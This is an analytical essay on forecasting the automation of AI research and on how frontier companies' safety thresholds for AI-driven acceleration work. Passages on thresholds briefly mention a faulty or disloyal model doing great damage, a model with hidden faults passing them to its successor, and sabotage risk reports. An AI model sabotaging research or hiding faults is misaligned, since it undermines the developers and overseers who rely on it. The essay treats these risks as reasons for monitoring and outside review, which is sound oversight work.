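Forecasters use coding trends to estimate when AI will be able to do AI research without people. In a common method, the forecaster extends the trend in METR's time horizons, chooses a horizon at which AI could take over all coding, and reads off a date. A second calculation estimates how much faster AI would improve after that date. Each step needs an assumption about how coding turns into research, and these assumptions can move the date by years.

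### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The second ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes the company's human researchers obsolete too. The third covers how quickly AI improves after that.

Coding trends matter most in the first stage. The model extends METR's trend and adjusts it, because growth in chips and staff may slow and AI may speed up research. The forecaster also has to guess what horizon would be enough for an Automated Coder. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped build the model, was unsure whether that horizon was a month or a hundred years. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, going from a 27-hour horizon to a working month would take nine or ten months, and reaching a hundred working years would take nearly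 four years.

The shape of the trend matters just as much. The AI Futures Project prefers a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, because an AI that beats people at tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, switching to steady doubling delayed the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

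Research judgement, which the AI Futures Project calls research taste, is a separate input and drives the second stage. Better coding lets a company run its experiments sooner, until it runs short of experiment compute, while better judgement lets it learn more from each experiment. A sudden gain in coding alone would therefore bring the first milestone forward, but the second stage would begin with weaker judgement and probably last longer.

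Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added a forecast based on coding speedup in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* because horizons are so hard to interpret. They assume that the speedup minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a speedup of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and a speedup of 20 for an Automated Coder. The speedup minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast for an Automated Coder is May 2028.

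This method does not require a guess about horizons, but it depends on knowing today's speedup. If the true speedup in August was 1.2, the date moves to spring 2029. Kokotajlo's doubling time also relies partly on Anthropic's staff surveys, which asked about output rather than coding time.

### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), written by Kwa, has eight and doesn't use time horizons at all. Its two main equations are

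rate of increase of S = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C · S))^v)

S is the efficiency of AI software, C is compute, L is human labour, and f is the share of AI R&D tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of these tasks, and v sets how quickly automation spreads as models improve. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute to research, and β makes each improvement harder to find than the last.

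People work only on the tasks that AI can't do. When AI can do half the tasks, twice as much human labour goes into each of the rest, and when it can do 90%, ten times as much. This speeds up research, which improves the software and further raises the share of tasks AI can do.

If v is one third, which is within Kwa's range, effective compute must grow about twentyfold to raise automation from 50% to 73%, and about a millionfold to raise it from 50% to 99%. Kwa's assumptions for early 2026 imply that effective compute grows 13-fold a year, with fivefold growth from software and 2.6-fold from chips. At that rate, going from 50% to 99% would take a little over five years. The full model also allows for faster research and slower growth in chips, and its median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

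This model doesn't separate coding from research judgement, so it can't represent an AI that programs excellently but has poor judgement. Kwa treats the early stages of judgement as part of the planning that coding requires, and leaves out judgement better than any human's. A coding gain therefore counts only if it raises the share of all research tasks that AI can do. Kwa uses the model to predict when research will be automated, not how fast AI improves afterwards.

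### Counting the same speedup twice

If AI was already helping researchers while a trend was being measured, the trend includes that help. A forecaster who extends the trend and then applies the full AI speedup has counted part of it twice. The correct calculation is

future rate = observed rate × expected speedup / speedup during the observed period

For example, suppose the time horizon doubled three times last year, while AI sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.2. Without AI, there would have been 2.5 doublings. The forecaster expects a speedup of 1.8 from now on, and the milestone is nine doublings away.

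| Method | Doublings per year | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the observed trend | 3 | 36 months |
| Replace the old speedup with the new one | 2.5 × 1.8 = 4.5 | 24 months |
| Apply the new speedup to the observed trend | 3 × 1.8 = 5.4 | 20 months |
| Let the speedup grow from 1.8 in the first year to 2.4 in the second | 4.5, then 6 | 21 months |

The third method double counts and puts the milestone four months too early if the speedup stays at 1.8. METR's simpler model avoids this error because its starting rate of fivefold growth a year already includes the help AI was giving in January 2026, and only automation beyond that level speeds up progress in the model. The risk of double counting is greater with recent data. Anthropic's capability index has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, so anyone who multiplied that new rate by an AI speedup of 1.7 would predict more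 than three times the old rate.

The opposite error is to extend a straight trend while the speedup is growing. If the last row of the table is right, the straight line puts the milestone 15 months too late. A straight line would be a good forecast if AI's contribution had stopped growing, or if it grew just fast enough to offset ideas becoming harder to find.

Time horizons have been doubling faster. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and METR's November 2026 figure is about 110. But the early acceleration coincided with large-scale reinforcement learning, at a time when AI gave researchers little help. A forecaster can't assume that the trend will keep accelerating just because it has before.

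### How the forecasts have fared

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt argued that AI that succeeds at about half of eight-hour engineering tasks would not speed up AI progress much. He guessed that such AI would make engineers about twice as fast. Since engineering is only part of research, and research only part of AI progress, he estimated that overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast. A fourfold coding speedup would raise that to only about 1.5 times. He gave a 15% chance that such AI would more than double the pace of progress.

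He was mainly wrong about when such AI would arrive. He assumed that it would need a horizon of 16 hours on METR's tasks, which he expected around the start of 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and by May the best models were near the limit of what METR could measure. His estimate of the resulting speedup has proved more accurate. METR's assessment implies that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast by the autumn, though with stronger models than he had described.

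His forecast for 2026, a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3, looks too low for the end of the year. It may be closer as an average for the year, since the speedup was probably much smaller in the first months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that during 2026 he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI R&D by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

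Ajeya Cotra underestimated how quickly coding scores would rise. In January 2026 she predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. A few weeks later, she explained in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she had used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, although horizons had doubled every three and a half months in 2025. Extrapolating the 2025 rate would have given 54 hours. After Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

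METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is much closer to Cotra's January forecast than to her revised one. But it comes from a new and harder set of tasks, so it doesn't settle which forecast was better. Cotra changed her view of research automation much less than her view of coding. She kept her estimate of a 10% chance that AI would automate AI R&D by the end of 2026, because models still seemed worse than people at research judgement. METR's assessment of Anthropic supports that distinction, because AI was speeding up research there without running it.

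The AI Futures Project has changed its dates most often. Its April 2025 model, published with a scenario called AI 2027, predicted full coding automation in 2027 or 2028. Its December 2025 model moved this to around 2032. About two years of the five-year difference arose because the new model assumed AI would help less before coding was fully automated, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August he moved it to November 2027.

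The largest revision came after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that even their most aggressive forecast from August gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 by November. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Kokotajlo previously had the earliest forecast, with a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029.

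Slow benchmark progress can't explain why the model underestimated the AI-driven speedup. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found quantitative progress at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, later revised to 75%. Yet the AI-driven speedup in November was five months ahead of that scenario. If METR is right about the cause, the forecasters' main error was in how they modeled the steps from faster coding to faster AI progress. Their correction for diminishing returns was sound, but the model as a whole still underestimated how much AI would help before full automation.

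METR's simpler model has a similar problem. Under Greenblatt's formula, a speedup of 1.7 means AI has about doubled the pace at which methods improve. Kwa's assumptions put α at 0.35 or less, so AI would have to automate at least 86% of research tasks to double the pace. That is hard to reconcile with how much of the work Anthropic's researchers still do themselves. Either extra labour helps research more than the model allows, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

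### What forecasters still disagree about

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extrapolating the recent pace of progress in research taste gave July or September 2027, even without further acceleration. Extrapolating the uplift reported by staff gave mid-2028. A method based on capability-index scores gave December 2027 if staff reports of past uplift were right, and July 2027 if there had been no meaningful automation a year earlier. The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because most rely on Anthropic's data.

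They also ran their full model and kept only the simulations with a speedup of 1.7 in November, which gave a median of February 2027. This treats a rough estimate as exact. METR thought the total acceleration might be only 1.3, and the model assigns small speedups a higher probability than large ones, so weighting every simulation by how well it fits METR's evidence would give a later date. Also requiring a speedup of only 1.2 in May made the predictions later, because it ruled out many of the simulations with the fastest growth.

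In the typical simulation that reached 1.7, AI had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions supports this, but the errors of judgement in Epoch AI's trials are evidence against it. If AI's research taste is weaker than the simulations assume, something else must explain the speedup, and the second stage could take longer.

Naam disputes the coding trend itself. At 80% reliability, the horizons in the AI 2027 scenario were 111 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 114 times as long as Google's. These ratios are strong evidence against reading a date for real automation directly from benchmark horizons, but weaker evidence against forecasts based on the measured pace of progress, which don't need a horizon for the Automated Coder.

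*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) questions how much of the speedup AI caused, and also the step from automated research to AI that outperforms top experts in virtually every field. The AI Futures Model treats that step as another milestone of AI research. Sceptics expect it to depend on things outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields. METR's assessment contains no evidence on this.

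### How to update on new evidence

Suppose a forecaster expects an Automated Coder in 12 months and automated research in 24, and then a new model comes out with a much longer time horizon. If the model's score is on the trend, neither date should change, because the forecast already assumed that improvement. If the score is three months ahead of the trend, the forecaster might now expect the Automated Coder in nine months. The date for automated research should get earlier by less than three months unless the model's judgement has also improved, because improving judgement was probably the slower step.

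Suppose good trials also show that researcher uplift has risen to 4. This is evidence that coding gains are speeding up research. Under Greenblatt's formula, the overall speedup rises from 1.31 to 1.76, so progress should be about 1.35 times as fast as when the forecaster measured the trend. Progress that would have taken 24 months now takes about 18, if experiment compute keeps growing as before. The forecaster shouldn't multiply the old rate by 1.76, because that rate already includes the effect of an uplift of 2.

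A break in the trend of a broad capability index justifies a larger update to the forecast, because the index measures the result of the whole process. If the index is rising 1.9 times as fast as the trend behind the forecast, progress that was expected to take 24 months will take less than 13, as long as the new rate lasts. This estimate replaces the 18-month one, since faster progress on the index already includes any contribution from the higher uplift. How long the new rate lasts depends on its cause.

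Even if AI caused the acceleration, faster progress towards automated research is only partial evidence about what happens after automation. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updates strongly towards automation arriving sooner, but only moderately towards progress continuing to accelerate afterwards on fixed compute. He now thinks each gain in AI capability adds more research labour than he had believed. He also thinks the speedup so far rules out the strictest claims about compute bottlenecks, but that a shortage of chips could still slow research later. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should instead conclude that ordinary research effort produced more progress than expected, which would also make the feedback after automation stronger.

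## Safety thresholds for automated AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set thresholds for AI that automates AI research, and say they will take more precautions if a model reaches them. They set these thresholds in advance because a company that trains a model stronger than its safeguards can handle may not be able to correct the mistake. Anthropic has one because faster AI research could quickly bring on the other dangers it tracks, such as AI that helps people make weapons.

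### What the three companies promise

Some thresholds are defined by a capability, such as being able to replace a researcher, and others by an effect, such as a faster pace of progress. The table lists the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026 version, in force since 8 July), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

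| Company | What would cross the threshold | Type | Baseline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Capability | Its research staff | More logging, security research, alignment tests and outside review |
| Anthropic | AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation | Effect | The pace expected without AI's help, and the fastest pace sustained without much of it | The same |
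| OpenAI (High) | AI helps as much as giving every researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant | Effect on staff | Its researchers in 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI (Critical) | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time for several months | Either | The pace in 2024 | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
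| Google DeepMind | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress | Effect | The historical pace | Security and deployment safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Capability | The team's full cost | Security and deployment safeguards |

The effect thresholds are much further apart than they look. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace of progress, which is Anthropic's threshold, requires a researcher uplift of about 5.3. Reaching five times the old pace, which is OpenAI's Critical threshold, requires an uplift of about 34, slightly beyond the range for which he intended the formula.

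OpenAI's High threshold looks far easier to reach. Giving every researcher one good assistant at most doubles the labour, and adding people helps less than making the existing ones faster, so the threshold probably corresponds to an uplift below 2. Yet in July OpenAI decided that none of its three GPT-5.6 models reached High in self-improvement (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). In the same month, Kwa estimated the uplift from coding agents at Anthropic to be around 2.5. Either OpenAI got much less uplift from its models than Anthropic did, or it expects a mid-career engineer to do more than write code quickly, such as work for weeks without supervision.

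OpenAI largely decides for itself whether its models have reached its threshold for AI self-improvement. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in the GPT-5.5 system card. Outside organisations had tested the model for biological and cyber risks. The critique also objects that OpenAI has never defined the safeguards that would meet its Critical standard. A promise to stop until those safeguards exist is strict as written, but OpenAI would also decide when they were good enough.

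Crossing its threshold wouldn't oblige Anthropic to stop. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguishes what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to pursue goals such as keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It recommends much more for the industry, including security that could withstand most operations by well-resourced states and a strong argument that even a malicious chief executive couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to these standards alone.

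Anthropic promises to delay development if it has crossed the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon cross it. It is unlikely to have that evidence while OpenAI's newest model roughly ties Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index. The most concrete consequence of crossing the threshold is that an outside reviewer must see the full risk report whenever the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk.

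In April 2026, Google DeepMind changed its rules, updating an earlier announcement to introduce "tracked capability levels" alongside its critical ones (Google DeepMind, 2025). In the framework's section on AI research, the tracked level covers a model's stealth and situational awareness. Automated research has only critical levels, so there is no separate, earlier level for research that AI has partly automated. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the new levels but finds that the company still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

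### How Anthropic counts a doubling

Anthropic defines a doubling as one year bringing as much progress as two years would have brought at the baseline pace. In its example, training compute and the efficiency of methods each triple in a baseline year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year. Anthropic warns readers not to confuse this doubling of overall progress with a doubling of researchers' productivity.

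The warning was necessary because the February version of the policy could be read both ways. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant progress in AI's overall capabilities. In July it revised the threshold again to deal with AI that only keeps progress from slowing down. Suppose a capability index used to rise by 14 points a year. Because ideas have become harder to find, it would now rise by 8 without AI, but with AI it rises by 16. AI has doubled the pace there would be without it, but the pace is only 1.14 times what it used to be.

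Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, which is meant to detect the start of a runaway process. Here, research might keep getting harder fast enough to cancel out AI's growing help. Defining a runaway process this way is reasonable, but a company in this position would depend on AI for half its progress, and a faulty or disloyal model could do great damage. Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI systems that could carry out serious sabotage, so the July change leaves a gap only if the company applies that threshold less carefully.

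The change came five weeks before a report in which Anthropic had to say whether it had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to alter or ignore thresholds they cross without visible harm. Anthropic published its reasons for the change, which makes it easier to judge, but outsiders can't tell whether the new wording affected the August decision.

### Anthropic's judgements in 2026

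Until late February, Anthropic's policy had a lower threshold, for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it. Anthropic acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

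Anthropic's February risk report put the danger of a catastrophe from automated research at "very low", and a survey of 16 staff was an important part of its evidence. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion, partly because a model can greatly speed up research before it replaces anyone. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests had since supported the conclusion and nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating a whole field of research.

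Anthropic reached a sound conclusion on weak evidence. METR asked it for larger surveys and more leading indicators, which change before the pace of progress does.

Anthropic's August risk report covered models as of 15 July. By then, models had reached the top of the scale on Anthropic's best task-based tests, so the tests were no longer useful, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research low, but with noticeably less conviction. It publicly acknowledged a large gain in research speed, "but not yet by a factor of 2", although its private estimate was just under 2.

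How close Anthropic was to its threshold depends on what that factor measured. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes a comparison between Anthropic's research with AI and the same research without it. If the factor was the research speedup, a value of 2 would make overall progress only about 1.7 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula, and the company would still have been some way from its threshold. If the factor already counted all of AI's effect on overall progress, Anthropic had almost reached the threshold.

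METR, which read the private version, concluded in November that the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. These judgements are compatible if models cross the threshold before they become dangerous. But Anthropic's public statement in August gave readers little reason to think that the July models might already have crossed it.

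Anthropic's position has since moved closer to METR's. Mowshowitz reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before his November article, estimated a speedup of at least 1.5, and that a later card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7. Cotra notes that Anthropic told investors, in the filing for its stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the policy, agreed with much of what METR found but thought it "hard to say exactly how much" AI had sped up the company's work.

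Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 four days after METR published its assessment. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, so Anthropic has probably not crossed the part of its threshold that concerns replacing staff. The disagreement is about the part that concerns doubling the pace of AI progress.

Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met that part too. METR's best estimate is that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, and METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. That easily meets Anthropic's condition, which requires only that automation be a plausible and substantial cause.

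There are two good reasons to hesitate before applying METR's estimate to Anthropic's policy. First, the estimate covers well-specified tasks, whereas the policy concerns AI's capabilities as a whole. Second, METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy uses the fastest pace Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Suppose the average was 15 points a year and the best run of three generations reached 18. A current pace of 28.5 would be 1.9 times the average but only about 1.6 times the best run. Anthropic has the scores and dates needed to compare the current pace with the policy's baseline, and could publish the calculation without revealing how it trains its models.

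However, the policy applies when Anthropic observes "or expects" a doubling, and a company that tells investors it may imminently meet the threshold comes close to saying that it expects to. Cotra is probably right, even if the current ratio is 1.6, if "expects" covers the next few months. If it covers only what the company believes about the present, whether Cotra is right remains open. Anthropic should say which it means, because the difference could amount to several months of preparation.

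### Early signals and late ones

An effect threshold is convincing because it measures what people are worried about, but it responds late. Suppose AI doubles an index's growth from 14 to 28 points a year. After one month, the newest model is only about one point above the old trend. If a single model's score is typically off by three points, nobody can be confident of a change until the gap reaches about six points, which takes five months.

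Publication adds further delay, because Anthropic issues a risk report only every three to six months, and each can describe models as they stood up to 30 days earlier. If the evidence becomes clear just too late for one report, the public may not learn of the acceleration until about a year after it began. By then, AI will have advanced as much as it would have in two years at the old pace. Anthropic also promises an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but the evidence needed for that decision takes months to appear.

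METR published its finding from the review of the July models 113 days after the date the August report covered. Its latest estimate is that models' time horizons double about every 110 days. At that rate, they would have doubled while outsiders waited to learn that the July models might have crossed the threshold.

Coding tests give much earlier warnings. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic made one level of autonomous ability a checkpoint for further testing and faster work on safeguards. Its tests then used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. By METR's measurements, GPT-5 could complete tasks at the short end of that range half the time when it came out in August 2025, and Opus 4.6 had passed the long end by February 2026. A company that started stronger security work on either date would have begun fifteen or nine months before METR's November 2026 assessment.

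If a company had treated rising scores on bug-fixing benchmarks as proof of faster research, its safety threshold would also have raised false alarms. Those scores were rising quickly in the first half of 2025, when programmers in METR's study took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI than without it.

In a hypothetical example, a company uses both kinds of evidence to assess 20 models over several years. Four of the models go on to double the pace of its research. A coding test flags all four, but also eight of the other 16, so only a third of its 12 warnings are correct. The company then runs a trial of researcher uplift for each of the 12 flagged models. These trials flag three of the four dangerous models and one of the eight harmless ones. Three of the four remaining warnings are correct, but the company has missed one dangerous model.

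A second test makes warnings more reliable but also causes some real cases to be missed. The company should take easy precautions once the coding test gives a warning and hold off on burdensome ones until the trial confirms it. Anthropic suggests it may be sensible to add earlier, easier-to-measure thresholds that trigger milder precautions, but its policy doesn't yet include one for automated research.

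A coding test is no longer useful as a warning once models solve nearly all of it. A low score is good evidence that a model can't replace researchers, since it can't do even the well-specified part of their work, but a score of 98% is compatible with either a 1.3-fold or a tenfold uplift. Anthropic reached this point in August, so it now has to rely on measures of the models' effect on research progress, which are delayed.

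### The cost of being early or late

Acting too early wastes time and money, and can delay useful products and safety research. It can also make the world less safe if a careful company slows down while others continue. Anthropic gives this as the main reason it no longer promises to meet its strictest standards when others don't, since the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI progress.

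Acting too late can cause irreversible damage. A hostile state could use a stolen model to speed up its weapons research, or a model with hidden faults could help train its successor and pass them on. Good security also takes a long time to build. If it takes a year and AI has doubled the pace of progress, a company that starts when it crosses the threshold will not be secure until AI has advanced by what used to take two years.

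We can compare the two errors with a simple rule:

act if p > C / (C + L)

A company can err by acting when it hasn't crossed the threshold or by failing to act when it has. If the two errors are equally harmful, it should act when the chance that it has crossed is above 50%. If failing to act is ten times as harmful, it should act when the chance is above about 9%. Waiting until it is 95% sure makes sense only if acting unnecessarily is 19 times as harmful as failing to act when needed, which is very hard to believe when the action is better logging or an outside review.

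Two companies could both set their threshold at "double the rate of progress" and still act at very different times, depending on how sure they need to be. METR estimates a ratio of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Taken at face value, these figures put the chance that the true ratio is at least 2 at a little under 40%. With the same degree of uncertainty, a company that had to be 95% sure of a doubling would not act until it measured a ratio of about 2.6, while a company that acted once the chance of a doubling reached 5% would do so at about 1.5.

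Acting within the margin of error has a precedent in cybersecurity. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI promptly told the public and security experts that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". It later rated the model Critical and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions before release. So a company can act on a doubt without halting everything. Anthropic similarly promised sabotage reports for models that it didn't believe had crossed its threshold.

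The case for acting under uncertainty is weaker when the measure is disruptive. If a company halted its largest training run every time it couldn't exclude a doubling, competitors could overtake it and its staff would soon stop taking the threshold seriously. A 40% chance is ample reason to record what AI agents do to training code and to let outsiders check the evidence. Whether it justifies a long halt depends on how the company weighs the harm of acting late against that of letting a less careful rival lead, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

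### Amodei's proposals

Rules that apply to every leading company would reduce the penalty for slowing down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but called for a slowdown in September, arguing that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed laws that would require leading developers to assess their risks, admit outside testers and host evaluators inside the company. The government could block training it considered too risky, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

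The waiting period addresses automated research most directly. It would give evaluators time to examine a model before it could affect its successor, and it need not slow progress much. Suppose a company's current model gives an uplift of 4 and the new one would give 8. Under Greenblatt's formula, overall progress would be about 2.4 times the old pace with the new model and 1.8 times without it. A 75-day wait would set the company back by only about three weeks, because its researchers could keep using the current model. The loss would be greater if the new model could do research that people and older models couldn't do at all.

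Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the law to keep out competitors. The worry is reasonable, because a company with thousands of staff can host evaluators and wait for permission more easily than a small one. Lawmakers could partly address it by applying the rules only to developers with the most capable models, and Anthropic already recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. But this wouldn't help a new company about to catch up with the leaders.

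Developers in other countries might not wait, and a secret model is hard to regulate. In its policy, Anthropic calls on governments to harmonise their standards for this reason. The law would also have to define "much stronger". If it used a capability index, companies could release a series of small improvements, each below the limit, so the law would have to count the total gain since the last model evaluators examined.

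Anthropic could redact what METR published, and METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". A public body with a legal right to see a company's evidence could at least check whether the company's public statement matched its private estimate, even if the body kept the details secret for the same commercial reasons. METR had this advantage only in part.

### A reporting sheet for one model

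A company could bring the evidence together on one page for each new model. The sheet below is for an invented model, Model K, which the company has used internally for three months.

| Measure | Result | Uncertainty | Action it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | Solves 71% of 200 unpublished repair tasks; the previous model solved 58% | ±6 points, and reviewers would accept repairs for only 52% of the tasks | Start a trial with researchers and collect compute records |
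| Measured work | Coding speedup of 2.5 in a randomised trial | 1.8 to 3.5 | Log and review what AI agents change in the training code |
| Researcher uplift | 1.7 | 1.3 to 2.2 | Repeat the trial with the next model |
| Research speedup | 1.3 | 1.1 to 1.7 | No separate action, because it comes from the uplift estimate |
| Index trend | Slope ratio of 1.6 | 1.1 to 2.3 | Call in outside reviewers and bring security work forward |
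| Cause | AI accounts for about 40% of the extra speed | 10% to 80% | Keep training, but stagger access to the next model |

Coding made up 40% of the company's research work before AI. The trial measured a coding speedup of 2.5, and staff records suggest that AI makes the other work 1.3 times as fast. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, researcher uplift is 2.5^0.4 × 1.3^0.6, or about 1.7. The low estimate uses the bottom of the trial's range and assumes AI doesn't speed up other work. The high estimate uses the top of the range and a speedup of 1.6 on other work.

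Greenblatt's formula turns an uplift of 1.7 into a research speedup of 1.34 and an overall speedup of 1.23. The wide range for research speedup also allows for exponents between 0.3 and 0.7. The index is rising 1.6 times as fast as before, so AI explains 0.23 of the extra 0.6, or about 40%. Something else probably explains the rest. The most likely candidate is the growth of the company's training runs, which sped up in the spring according to the compute records.

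A reader who saw only the coding score or only the index would miss this, and one who saw only the index might credit AI with the whole acceleration. The sheet also keeps the company from counting one trial as three separate pieces of evidence, since coding speedup, researcher uplift and research speedup all depend on it.

The company has adopted Anthropic's threshold. With a slope ratio of 1.6 and this much uncertainty, there is about a 12% chance that the true pace has doubled, and AI could plausibly be a substantial cause. The company judges that failing to log its agents' work or call in reviewers when needed would be at least ten times as bad as doing so needlessly. Those steps are therefore worthwhile above a 9% chance, and the company should take them now. It considers a needless halt to training about as bad as a missed one, so a halt would require a chance of about 50%, far above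 12%.

The decision should expire when the next model is ready for internal use or after three months, whichever comes first. If a new trial put researcher uplift above 5, that alone would imply a doubling under Greenblatt's formula. The company should then keep that model out of its successor's training until the reviewers finish, rather than wait several more months for the index to confirm the doubling.
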